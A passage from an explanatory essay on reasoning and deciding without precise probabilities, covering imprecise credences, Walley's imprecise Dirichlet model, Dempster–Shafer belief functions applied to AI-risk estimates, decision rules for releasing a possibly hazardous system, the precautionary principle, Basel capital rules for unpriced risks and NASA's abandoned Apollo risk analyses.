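These stories give people a reason to doubt that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones. But neither the stories nor unresolved disputes imply that the probability of catastrophe is 50 per cent. If three independent disputes each have an even chance of going badly, the probability is 12.5 per cent when catastrophe requires all three to go badly and 87.5 per cent when one is enough.

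Irving's recommendation hardly depends on his 50 per cent estimate, though. Suppose that a pause would remove only a tenth of the risk, and that extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as pausing. Someone minimising expected loss would pause at any probability of extinction above 1 per cent, so Irving could cut his estimate to 5 per cent and give the same advice. A critic who wants to wait for better data would weaken the recommendation more by showing that the data will arrive in time, or that a pause would not reduce the risk, than by disputing the estimate.

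## Ranges, belief functions and other statements short of a single number

Irving would give the same advice whether he put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent or at 50, so he could have published that range instead of one figure. Philosophers and statisticians use the term *imprecise probability* for a range or set of probabilities given in place of a single number. The engineer would pay at most €1 for a ticket that pays €100 if her dam fails, and would not sell one for less than €20, so her imprecise probability of failure is 1 to 20 per cent.

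The philosophers Isaac Levi and James Joyce and the statistician Peter Walley all hold that some evidence is too vague to justify any exact number, even for someone with unlimited time and computing power. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) argues against them, but first gives an example in their favour. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on such strangers, and a 54 per cent probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems no better an answer than 18 or 91 per cent. A range such as 10 to 80 per cent seems to fit the evidence better than any of these. Levi wrote that declining to choose a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgement" that any number would be arbitrary. The defensible version of the strong principle is that no *exact* credence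 is rational in such cases.

### How much evidence, and which way it points

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another, which may be bent, has never been tossed. Alexander would give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence, which is even for both coins, from its weight, which is the amount of evidence. A range can show the difference in weight, since the tested coin gets a narrow range around 0.5 and the untested one gets 0 to 1.

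Bayesians answer that exact credences also reflect the amount of evidence, through how much they change when new evidence arrives. Under Laplace's rule, one more head raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.505 for the tested coin and from 0.5 to 0.667 for the untested one. That is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that it does not justify many people's preference for betting on the tested coin.

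The width of a range is only a rough guide to the amount of evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails, the range will be wide even though there is plenty of testimony. Anyone who publishes a wide range should therefore explain whether the evidence is scarce or conflicting.

Exact numbers can also lead to a range. Suppose two pumps protect a reactor and each fails one time in 100. The chance that both fail is anywhere from zero to one in 100, depending on how often the same flood or faulty part disables both. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 10,000, which is correct only if the pumps fail independently.

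### Two imaginary trials

Walley worked out a way to turn a record of trials into a range, which he set out in 1996. Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* is about drawing marbles from a bag, but the method works for accidents too. The analyst adds a few imaginary trials to the real ones and leaves their outcomes open. With two imaginary trials, and k events in N real ones, the range runs from

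k/(N + 2) to (k + 2)/(N + 2)

The lower end treats neither imaginary trial as an event, and the upper end treats both as events.

| Record | Walley's range | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No trials | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 trials, no events | 0 to 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 100 trials, no events | 0 to 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 trials, 10 events | 0.010 to 0.012 | 0.011 |

Laplace's estimate is always the midpoint of Walley's range, because Laplace's rule counts one of the two imaginary trials as an event. For 100 clean trials, the upper end of the range is 0.020, which is below the 3 per cent given by the rule of three, because the range contains only the best estimates that different reasonable people might make for the next trial. A regulator who treated 0.020 as a worst case would understate the danger.

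An advantage of the range is that it does not depend on how the other outcomes are classified. Suppose six draws of Walley's marbles produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The range for red on the next draw is 1/8 to 3/8, whether the categories are "red" and "other" or four named colours. A Bayesian who starts by treating all the possible proportions as equally likely gets 0.25 with the first classification and 0.2 with the second. Alexander's answer of 50 per cent for a wholly ignorant person had the same defect of depending on the classification.

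But somebody still has to choose the number of imaginary trials, written as s. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. Using 1 instead of 2 roughly halves the upper end for a clean record. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, applied the method to systems with backup components. Their example is a system with four such components that has had 36 breakdowns, of which 35 involved one component and one involved two. One published prior implies that all four components will fail together in 0.1 per cent of future breakdowns, and another implies 2.5 per cent, a spread they call "somewhat alarming". They prefer a range, and think that anything from 1 to 10 imaginary trials is reasonable here. With no other information,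 the upper end would then be anywhere from 2.7 to 22 per cent. They also let the analyst set limits from experience, which narrows the range but brings back some of the judgement that the method was meant to replace.

In *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, Bernard (2006) explains that a single observation settles the estimate when s, the number of imaginary trials, is close to zero, but that as s grows, "You never learn anything!" If s were a million, 100 trials without the event would still leave a range of 0 to 0.9999 for its probability.

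Withholding an estimate is the extreme case of giving a range. A probability "between 0 and 1" excludes nothing, so it tells listeners no more about the danger than declining to answer would. A speaker who can't give a single number can still give a narrower range, and silence is right only if the evidence excludes nothing. Even the captain with the missing file had enough evidence to exclude some probabilities.

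### A range that never narrows

Complete openness about a risk can prevent evidence from narrowing the range of credences. Suppose an official has no idea whether a dam's design is flawed and allows every credence from 0 to 1. Then a crack appears, of a kind ten times as likely in a flawed dam as in a sound one. Bayes' rule raises a credence of 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and one of 50 per cent to 91 per cent. But it also raises 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent, and still lower credences move up to fill the values below that. The range is therefore still 0 to 1, and a hundred more such cracks would not narrow it.

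Philosophers call this problem belief inertia. Walley's model also starts from 0 to 1 but does narrow, because each committee member's starting opinion counts for only two imaginary trials, which ten real trials outweigh. Walley regarded a completely open starting range as a trivial model of complete ignorance, but pointed out that a nearly open one can still lead to useful conclusions. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody's range should ever be completely open. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, sees a wider problem for anyone who insists on keeping every credence compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

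If people who say they will withhold an estimate "until there is data" treat every probability as equally open and every prior opinion as equally respectable, no data will ever be enough. They should be able to say in advance which findings would make them exclude some values.

### When evidence widens the range

The philosopher Roger White objected that imprecise probabilities can make a person less certain for no good reason. Suppose a bettor has no idea whether a lake is deep. A friend who does know writes the true answer, "deep" or "shallow", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. The friend paints over the original markings, so nobody can see which side is heads, and tosses the coin. It lands with "deep" showing.

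Before the toss, the bettor's credence in heads was 0.5. Now the coin has landed heads if and only if the lake is deep. The bettor's range for the lake being deep is 0 to 1, so the range for heads must be the same. If "shallow" had come up, the range for heads would also have been 0 to 1. White thought this absurd, because the bettor knew beforehand that either result would lead to this range, and people should not hold an opinion they already know they will give up.

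The committee helps explain why the range widens. After "deep", a member who is 90 per cent sure that the lake is deep should be 90 per cent sure of heads, and one who is 20 per cent sure should be 20 per cent sure of heads. They all agreed before the toss because the coin was fair, but now their answers depend on what they believe about the lake. The two results give the same range but leave the bettor in different states, because the members who believe the lake is deep expect heads after "deep" and tails after "shallow".

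I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with exact credences never expects free information to do harm. That guarantee can fail for someone with a range, which is a drawback of using ranges. But it can be sensible for a range to widen, as it was when the duty manager could not find the captain's file and the general accident rate stopped being a good guide to the flight. White's coin is stranger only because both possible results widen the range, whereas finding the file would have left the manager's range narrow.

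### Turning down five dollars

Elga's objection is about choices. Suppose a woman's range for rain tomorrow is 10 to 80 per cent, and a bookmaker tells her he will offer two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it stays dry. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. If she takes both, she gains $5 whether or not it rains.

Anyone with an exact credence will accept at least one of the two bets, since A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60 per cent and B is favourable if it is above 40. But given her range, the average value of A could be anything from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B anything from −$7.50 to $10, so neither is clearly worth taking. Several proposed rules for choosing with a range, including Levi's and Walley's, therefore allow her to refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee her $5. Elga concludes that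 perfectly rational people have exact credences.

If she treated her range as its midpoint, 45 per cent, she would value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45. But evidence too vague to support an exact credence surely can't support an exact price either.

A better reply is to judge each option by its worst average result across the range, and to look ahead to the second bet. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone could lose $7.50 on average, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts A, she will accept B, because the pair guarantees $5. So she accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument does not defeat this rule, though the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that his assumptions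 about rationality are too strong, and they would allow her to refuse both bets.

Elga's example describes a mistake that governments could easily make, though it does not show that vague evidence justifies exact credences. One ministry might reject a project that pays off only if winters get wetter, and another might reject one that pays off only if they get drier, even though the two projects together would pay off either way. Each ministry could defend its refusal by pointing to the wide range.

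### Belief and Plausibility

Another way to avoid a single number is to measure the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed the mathematics for this in the 1960s and 1970s. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends this method to people who assess dangers from AI.

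Lohn's example is a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, but not the other three. *Belief* is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, so the Belief that the die will land on a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is the share that does not contradict the claim. Only the two blank faces count against a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two, 3/6, measures ignorance. The Belief that the die will *not* show a star is 2/6, so the two Beliefs add up to one half, whereas the probabilities of a star and no star must add up to one.

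For the die, this is equivalent to a range. The true chance of a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and Manski's bounds would be the same. One way to get a single probability is to ignore the hidden faces, which gives 1/3 because one of the three visible faces has a star. That assumes the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, and nothing about the die supports the assumption.

Lohn writes an assessment as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the method that gives 1/3 for the die becomes

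p = C/(C + N)

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] and one with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give catastrophe a probability of 0.25. The first has no ignorance and thinks that the world is random, with a catastrophe happening one time in four. The second knows almost nothing. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.25 for the first and 0.997 for the second. A minister who hears "25 per cent" from both cannot tell that more research might completely change the second expert's answer but would be wasted on the first.

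Lohn also uses triplets to suggest that some disagreements about AI may be smaller than they look. In one study, a group of people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, while a group of sceptics put it at 0.001. Those figures would follow from the triplets [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], respectively. Both groups would then have the same Belief in catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is. Nobody asked the two groups for triplets, so this is only a possibility.

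The formula for p is the weakest part of the scheme because it leaves out ignorance. In the second expert's case, it bases a probability on only 0.4 per cent of the total. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give 0.499, about twice the formula's result. For an expert with no evidence either way, whose triplet is [0, 0, 1], the formula gives zero divided by zero, which amounts to withholding an estimate, as Walley's range of 0 to 1 did.

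The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a thousandth of the evidence about AI would be, whereas on a die a share of the evidence is a number of faces. Lohn admits that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable" and that policymakers should treat experts' figures for them with the same scepticism. He also expects that high Plausibility figures may prompt more aggressive policy. They should not do so alone, because any danger that nobody has investigated has a Plausibility of 1. His most practical advice, which needs no arithmetic, is that officials who ask an expert for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

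### Witnesses who contradict each other

Belief functions were designed largely for combining evidence from several sources. In Lohn's example, which uses characters from the board game Cluedo, Mrs Peacock, who is 80 per cent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75 per cent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. On its own, Mrs Peacock's testimony gives a Belief of 0.8 in Mustard's guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable her testimony isn't evidence either way.

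If there was only one murderer, the witnesses cannot both be reliable. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 for that impossible case, 0.2 for the case where only Mrs Peacock is reliable, 0.15 for the case where only Miss Scarlett is, and 0.05 for neither. Dempster's rule discards the impossible 0.6 and scales up the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's. A rule due to Ronald Yager counts the 0.6 as ignorance, which leaves a Belief of 0.2 in Mustard's guilt and 0.15 in Plum's. A jury might reasonably convict nobody on either set of figures, but Dempster's rule gives a Belief in Mustard's guilt two and a half times as high as Yager's.

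Results vary even more when nobody knows what an expert's number means. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, each expert has some evidence for the catastrophe and none against it, and their combined Belief is 0.32. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, Dempster's rule gives 0.042 and Yager's gives 0.03. The same two statements can lead to a figure well above both experts' or well below both, depending on how the analyst reads them. Multiplying the experts' figures is also wrong if they have merely read the same articles, as many people who write about AI have. Lohn recommends a kind of averaging for such cases.

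The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh gave the best-known objection to Dempster's rule. Two doctors examine a patient. One is 99 per cent sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1 per cent. The other is 99 per cent sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1 per cent. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the conflicting combinations and divides 0.0001 by the total that remains, which is also 0.0001. The result is certainty that the patient has a tumour, although both doctors considered it very unlikely.

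A defender can answer that each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If both were right, a tumour would be the only possibility left, and ordinary probability theory would agree, so the mistake is to accept the zeros. If the analyst allows a 10 per cent chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 0.47 in meningitis, 0.47 in concussion and 0.01 in a tumour. A modest allowance for error therefore removes the absurd result, much as an allowance for model error changed the collider estimate. But the rule does not show that the allowance is needed. An analyst who combines experts' opinions should report how much they conflicted before reporting the result, and where nearly all of the total is conflict, as with Zadeh's doctors, the conflict is the main finding.

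Lohn concedes that these rules can produce paradoxes and that no single rule is always best. He quotes Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of the theory, who called it "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered". Describing evidence seems the best use for the theory, because the triplets help experts state what they know, but the calculations that follow depend heavily on assumptions about independence and error.

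### Six levels of detail

Engineers have long had options other than giving a single number or no estimate. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (1996), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University arranged them in six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The examples in the table concern an imaginary dam.

| Level | What the analyst states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard and how it could arise | Water could seep under the dam and wash away its foundation |
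| 1 | The worst case | The dam bursts at night with a full reservoir and kills 10,000 people |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A burst would kill no more than 2,000 people |
| 3 | A best estimate | The chance of a burst is one in 4,000 a year, and it would kill about 300 people |
| 4 | A probability for each size of loss | The chance of more than 100 deaths is one in 5,000 a year, and of more than 1,000 deaths one in 40,000 |
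| 5 | Several such sets of probabilities, for different assumptions | The chance of more than 1,000 deaths is one in 200,000 a year on one model and one in 8,000 on another |

A higher level is not always better. Level 0 is enough if the remedy is cheap. Level 1 is less useful than it looks, because someone can nearly always imagine a worse case. At level 2, deciding which cases are "plausible" is an implicit judgement of probability, and two agencies that draw the line in different places will produce bounds that nobody can compare. Someone who refuses to use probabilities can therefore work honestly at levels 0 and 1, but not at level 2.

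A well-founded range belongs at level 5 because it shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. It takes more work than a best guess. The UN's climate panel instead attaches a verbal confidence rating to many of its findings.

### When managers may answer with an interval

Ranges would be of little practical use if only statisticians could give them. Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, tested whether managers at German manufacturers could. Every quarter from 2013 to 2017, the ifo Institute in Munich asked managers how likely their sales were to rise that quarter. They could answer with a single percentage, an interval or "don't know".

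Among the 422 firms that answered at least five times, 76 per cent gave an interval at least once. In a typical quarter, 28 per cent of the managers who were unsure of the outcome gave one. Most firms switched between intervals and single numbers, and intervals became more common during the Greek debt crisis of 2015. In a later survey, nearly two thirds of firms said they would choose an interval when they expected unusual sales. Only about 40 per cent cited caution, and fewer cited missing information, although firms that often used intervals cited both reasons more frequently.

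The managers who gave intervals were as sophisticated as the others. About 80 per cent of firms in each group based their answers on regular quantitative planning. The managers therefore seem to have used intervals deliberately to express doubt, which a survey that allowed only a single percentage would have hidden.

Giving intervals did not make the managers' forecasts more accurate. Managers who gave low single probabilities saw their sales rise more often than they had predicted, and those who gave high ones saw them rise less often. The midpoints of the intervals were wrong in the same way and by about as much. Although the managers knew their own businesses and had years of sales figures, most of their intervals, which averaged 17 percentage points wide, did not contain the actual frequency of sales increases. The intervals that did contain it were mostly fairly high ones.

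## Deciding without a probability

A manager who puts the chance of higher sales at 30 to 47 per cent still has to decide how much steel to order. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing without a single probability, and different rules can lead to different decisions on the same facts.

### Three rules for one decision

Suppose a company has built an automated system and does not know whether it is safe. It can release the system now, delay it to add safeguards, or abandon it. The table shows how much each option would cost everyone affected, in millions of pounds. An option's *regret* in a given state is how much more it costs than the least costly option in that state. The last column gives each option's greatest regret.

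| Option | Loss if safe | Loss if hazardous | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 1,000 | 880 |
| Delay with safeguards | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| Abandon | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The most cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the option with the best worst case. The worst losses are 1,000, 200 and 120, so the company abandons the system. The rule needs no probability, but it ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. If better safeguards cut the worst loss from delaying to 121, the company would still have to abandon the system, losing 100 more in the safe state to lose 1 less in the hazardous one. That makes sense only if the hazardous state is at least 100 times as likely as the safe one.

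Another rule is to minimise the greatest regret. If the system is safe, the smallest available loss is 0, so delaying has a regret of 20 and abandoning has a regret of 120. If it is hazardous, the smallest available loss is 120, so delaying has a regret of 80. The company therefore delays. This seems more sensible, but the answer can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the company could also build a defence against such systems, with a loss of 300 if they are safe and 50 if they are hazardous. The greatest regret from delaying rises to 150, because the smallest available loss in the hazardous case is now 50. The greatest regret is still 120 for abandoning, and it is 300 for the defence. The company would switch from delaying to abandoning because of a defence it does not intend to build, so whoever lists the options can influence the decision.

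Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, analysed the rule used for Elga's pair of bets. The rule judges each option by its worst average result across a set of probabilities. For losses, it chooses the option whose highest expected loss is smallest. If the chance that the system is hazardous is between 1 and 20 per cent, the highest expected losses are 200 for releasing, 56 for delaying and 120 for abandoning, so the company delays. If the range is 1 to 60 per cent, the highest expected loss for delaying rises to 128, so the company abandons the system. With a range of 0 to 100 per cent, the rule is the same as maximin.

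The rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, which no single credence can explain. The number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 60, so the lowest average payoff is €33 for the bet on red and zero for the bet on black. It is €33 for red or yellow and €67 for black or yellow. People who follow the rule therefore choose red in the first case and black or yellow in the second, as most people do.

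Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule. They kept Savage's assumption that people can compare any two options. But they required the order of two options to stay the same only when both are mixed with the same guaranteed payment, rather than with any shared gamble. They also assumed that people like to hedge when they don't know the odds. The theorem does not determine which set of probabilities the evidence supports. In this table the choice depends only on the top of the range, so an adviser who wants the company to abandon the system only has to argue that the upper limit should be 60 per cent instead of 50.

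### When a range is enough

The company may not need any of these rules. Let p be the probability that the system is hazardous. The expected losses are

release: 1,000p

delay: 20(1 − p) + 200p = 20 + 180p

abandon: 120

Delaying is better than releasing if p is above 20/820 (about 2.4 per cent) and better than abandoning if p is below 100/180 (about 55.6 per cent). An optimist who puts the danger at 5 per cent and a pessimist who puts it at 40 per cent should both delay, so they don't need to agree on the number. The risk can be estimated closely enough for this decision, even though the two estimates are 35 percentage points apart.

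*Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls choosing one option over another "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected value is at least as high under every probability in the set. If the better option depends on which probability is used, choosing the one with the higher minimum expected value is only "subjectively rational". If the range were 1 to 20 per cent, someone who put the risk at 1 per cent would release the system, because the expected loss would be 10 from releasing it and 21.8 from delaying. Delaying would still satisfy the Gilboa–Schmeidler rule, but the company could no longer tell a critic that every reasonable estimate supports delay.

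The limits depend on the losses, as the C/L threshold does for a single precaution. If the loss from releasing a hazardous system were 100,000 and the other losses stayed the same, the lower limit would fall from 2.4 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Two people who seem to disagree about whether the danger is probable enough to matter may instead disagree about how bad it would be.

When the losses are also uncertain, analysts can use *robust decision making*. They test each plan in many scenarios, look for one that performs acceptably in most of them, and identify where it fails. Suppose the company can tolerate a loss of up to 250. Abandoning always meets that limit. Delaying costs 20 plus whatever harm gets past the safeguards, so the safeguards must stop at least 77 per cent of the harm if an unprotected failure would cost 1,000, and more than 95 per cent if it would cost 5,000. Engineers can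 test safeguards against these targets without estimating how likely a failure is.

Someone still has to choose the limit and the scenarios. Leaving out the far-fetched scenarios is a judgement about probability, and engineers make the same kind of judgement when they call an upper bound "plausible".

### Precautions that carry their own risks

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting on a danger before anyone has measured it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) writes that its strongest forms put a burden of proof on people who create potential risks, and require regulation even if nobody can show that the activity is likely to do significant harm. He rejects these forms because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a regulator who took them seriously could not choose any of them.

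If the company's system detects tumours in scans, for example, abandoning it means doctors will miss some cancers. The loss of 120 then includes deaths, and the principle forbids abandoning the system for the same reason that it forbids releasing it. In practice, people who apply the principle usually avoid this deadlock by considering only the risks of the new technology, which in this case leaves out the patients whose cancers would be missed.

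A narrower precautionary principle, like the one Taleb and his co-authors reserve for irreversible ruin, is easier to defend. In his later book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein finds maximin appealing when nobody can assign probabilities, especially if the outcomes could be extremely bad, and suggests it could justify aggressive measures against global warming. The argument is strongest when the possible losses from going ahead have no known limit but those from caution do.

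Even then, someone may claim that caution could be catastrophic. Suppose a rival says that if the company abandons its system, a careless competitor will build a worse one and cause a loss of 5,000. Abandoning the system would then have the worst possible outcome of any option, so maximin would favour delay. The company can ignore this claim only if it thinks the claim is too improbable to count. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a principle that any conceivable harm can trigger, but has much less force against one that specifies how serious and how plausible the harm must be. However, someone then has to judge plausibility, which the principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

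### How uncertain is uncertain enough?

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, found the same problem in some philosophers' proposals to protect any AI with a significant probability of sentience, meaning the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. These proposals need a threshold for what counts as significant. Jonathan Birch, one of the philosophers, sets his without a number, at a chance of sentience that it would be "irresponsible to ignore". McClelland replies that nobody can confidently place an AI on either side of such a threshold, because researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and whether the signs they use for animals apply to machines.

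Others would avoid the question by not building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. People can apply this rule without a probability, but they have to decide which cases count as uncertain. Some people confidently rule out consciousness in current language models while others consider it an open question, so they would disagree about which models the ban covers. As McClelland writes, "we cannot even agree on how uncertain we are." An AI developer's promise to add safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability has the same problem, since someone must decide what evidence would be enough to rule it out.

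McClelland proposes asking a question that research can answer, which is whether an AI has any states that would feel good or bad *if* it were conscious. An AI without such states cannot suffer, just as sharks, which lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, cannot experience colour whether or not they are conscious. McClelland recommends not building AI that has such states, and puts the burden of proof on critics to show that progress in AI requires them. This question looks easier to answer, but it is still unclear which states count. One study that McClelland cites attributes "functional emotions" to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if those count, the recommendation would cover a model that its developer has already released.

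A regulator can avoid arguments about how uncertain a risk is by tying the rule to something anyone can check. Under "no file, no flight", the captain's file is either there or not. The cut-off may be arbitrary, and an excellent pilot may lose a day's work, but nobody has to decide how uncertain the airline is about the captain's training.

### Making the bank pay for missing prices

The Basel Committee, which sets standards that national supervisors apply to banks, has written a much more detailed rule of this kind. A bank that trades bonds, shares or currencies must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. With a supervisor's approval, it may calculate the amount with its own model. Before the current reform, it could model every risk in its trading portfolio, including those for which it had hardly any prices. The Committee's *Explanatory note on the minimum capital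 requirements for market risk* (2019) says the revised standard prevents this because modelling such risks involves significant uncertainty.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* applies its test to each "risk factor", meaning a market rate or price that affects the value of the bank's holdings. The bank must find either at least 24 real prices for it in a year, with no 90-day period containing fewer than four, or 100 in the past 12 months, however they are spaced. Only one price a day counts. A real price can come from the bank's own trade, a verifiable trade between two independent parties, or a quote that commits someone to buy or sell, but not from the bank's own valuation.

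If a factor fails, the bank must leave it out of the model and hold capital against a stress scenario instead. The *Internal models approach* requires this scenario to be at least as prudent as the bank's model is for other risks, which means calculating a loss at the 97.5 per cent level during a period of market stress. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must use the maximum possible loss. The rule therefore applies maximin only when the bank can neither find prices for the factor nor successfully defend a scenario.

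A risk can pass the test and still be poorly understood. A set of 24 daily prices will include, on average, fewer than one from the worst 2.5 per cent of days, so a bank can meet the minimum without any prices from those days. The Committee treats the count as necessary but not sufficient, and supervisors can still exclude a factor if they find the bank's data unsuitable.

The extra capital gives banks a reason to look for data. If a bank has to hold €50 million more for a factor that fails than its model would require, and its shareholders want a return of 10 per cent a year, the bank would gain by paying up to €5 million a year for prices that let the factor pass. The Basel Committee noted in *Revisions to the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2018) that firms had begun setting up schemes to pool their prices, but that confidentiality might stop them from sharing the actual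 figures. The current standard lets a data vendor tell a bank how many prices it has observed, on which dates and for which instruments, provided that someone audits the vendor. The bank can then prove that a market is active without learning what its competitors paid.

Data pools still depend on firms that may have little to gain from joining. DeFrancesco reported in *Global Fragmentation Looms in FRTB Data Pooling Stand-Off* that regional banks with valuable local data were reluctant to take part. A bank that does not use its own model does not need to pass the test and may prefer to keep its prices private.

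The case for charging the bank is that it chose the trade, earns the profit and can usually find prices more cheaply than its supervisor can. A regulator could similarly charge each operator responsible for the 300 unreported deployments of the automated system as if 5 per cent of its share had ended in a serious incident, until it produces its logs. This would create the penalty for silence that Milgrom's argument needs. Operators who never kept logs would pay as well, so nobody could escape the charge by pretending to have nothing to disclose. The charge differs from the penalty in Dye's model, which reduced disclosure as it rose and which the seller paid only if caught withholding. An operator would pay for missing data whether or not anyone suspected concealment, and one with a clean log would always save money by showing it.

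Such a charge is less fair when nobody could have obtained the data. Some crops trade heavily in one season and hardly at all in another, and the first version of the Basel test failed any factor that went more than a month without a price. In March 2018 the Basel Committee said it had seen no compelling evidence of a problem and would not change the rule without such evidence. By January 2019 it had found that the rule's effect was much greater than it had estimated, and had replaced the one-month limit with the 90-day one. It expected the changes as a whole to cut the capital for these factors by 60 per cent.

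Besides finding data, banks can respond to a costly data rule by asking for a softer one, or by giving up modelling and using the regulator's standard formulas. The European Commission (2026) issued a temporary easing of the market-risk rules in June, arguing that European banks must be able to compete on equal terms with their international peers. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission submits rules easing capital requirements for investment banks*, the easing covers the price test and lasts three years from January 2027. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reported that UBS and Bank of Montreal had chosen the standard formulas. Bautzer (2026), in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*, found that the June relief had done little to encourage European banks to use their own models. The price test is only one of several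 hurdles for these models, so it may not be the main reason banks avoid them. But a bank that uses the standard formulas doesn't need to collect 24 prices a year for anything, so it loses its incentive to supply data.

### When to gather data first

The company with the automated system could also pay for a test before it decides. Suppose a perfect test costs 20. If the system is safe, the company releases it and loses 20. If the system is hazardous, the company abandons it and loses 140 in total. The expected loss is 20 + 120p, which is lower than for any of the three original options if p is between 2.3 and 83.3 per cent. A company that can't say whether p is 5 or 80 per cent should therefore buy the test. A perfect test that costs more than about 53 is not worth buying at any value of p.

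Real tests make mistakes, and a test that sounds good can be almost worthless. Suppose a test catches four out of five hazardous systems and gives a false alarm for one safe system in ten. A company that starts with a credence of 10 per cent that its system is hazardous would raise it to 47 per cent if the system failed the test, and would still delay. If the system passed, the credence would fall to 2.4 per cent, just low enough to release it. Releasing would then be only slightly better than delaying, so the test would reduce the company's expected loss by only 0.2, from 38 to 37.8. If the test missed only one hazardous system in 100, with the same rate of false alarms, it would reduce the expected loss by 15.4. The company should therefore ask which results would change its decision, and spend its money on making those results reliable.

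Waiting for a test often loses more than the test itself costs. If patients and the company lose 5 in benefits for each month of waiting, even a perfect and free test is not worth waiting for if it takes 11 months or more. Waiting also achieves nothing if the answer will come after the choice has become irreversible, as Irving worries will happen with AI, or if no amount of research can settle the question, as McClelland believes about machine consciousness.

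These sums apply when nobody is in danger during the test, as with a system the company has not yet released. But a dam that may be unsound is already holding back water. Its owner can lower the reservoir while engineers drill into the foundation, and refill it if they find solid rock. The owner loses some electricity or irrigation water for a few months, but the people downstream face less risk while the engineers collect data.

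## When institutions withheld or published a number

The dam's owner can lower the reservoir without saying how likely the dam is to fail, because the reason for caution is obvious while engineers are drilling. Institutions' reasons for withholding a number are often less clear, and missing data is not always the main one. NASA, for example, stopped calculating the risk of its crewed flights because it disliked the results.

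### Apollo and the Space Shuttle

When NASA planned the Moon landings, it had no past Moon flights to count, but it did have test results for many components. Engineers can use such results to estimate the risk of a whole mission. In a method called probabilistic risk analysis, they work out which combinations of failures would end in disaster, estimate the probability of each and add them up. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones, 2021) reports that one calculation during Apollo predicted that 30 astronauts would die before 3 returned safely, even if every system worked as well as any before it. Another put the chance of success below 5 per cent. NASA's Administrator felt that "the numbers could do irreparable harm" and ended the analyses.

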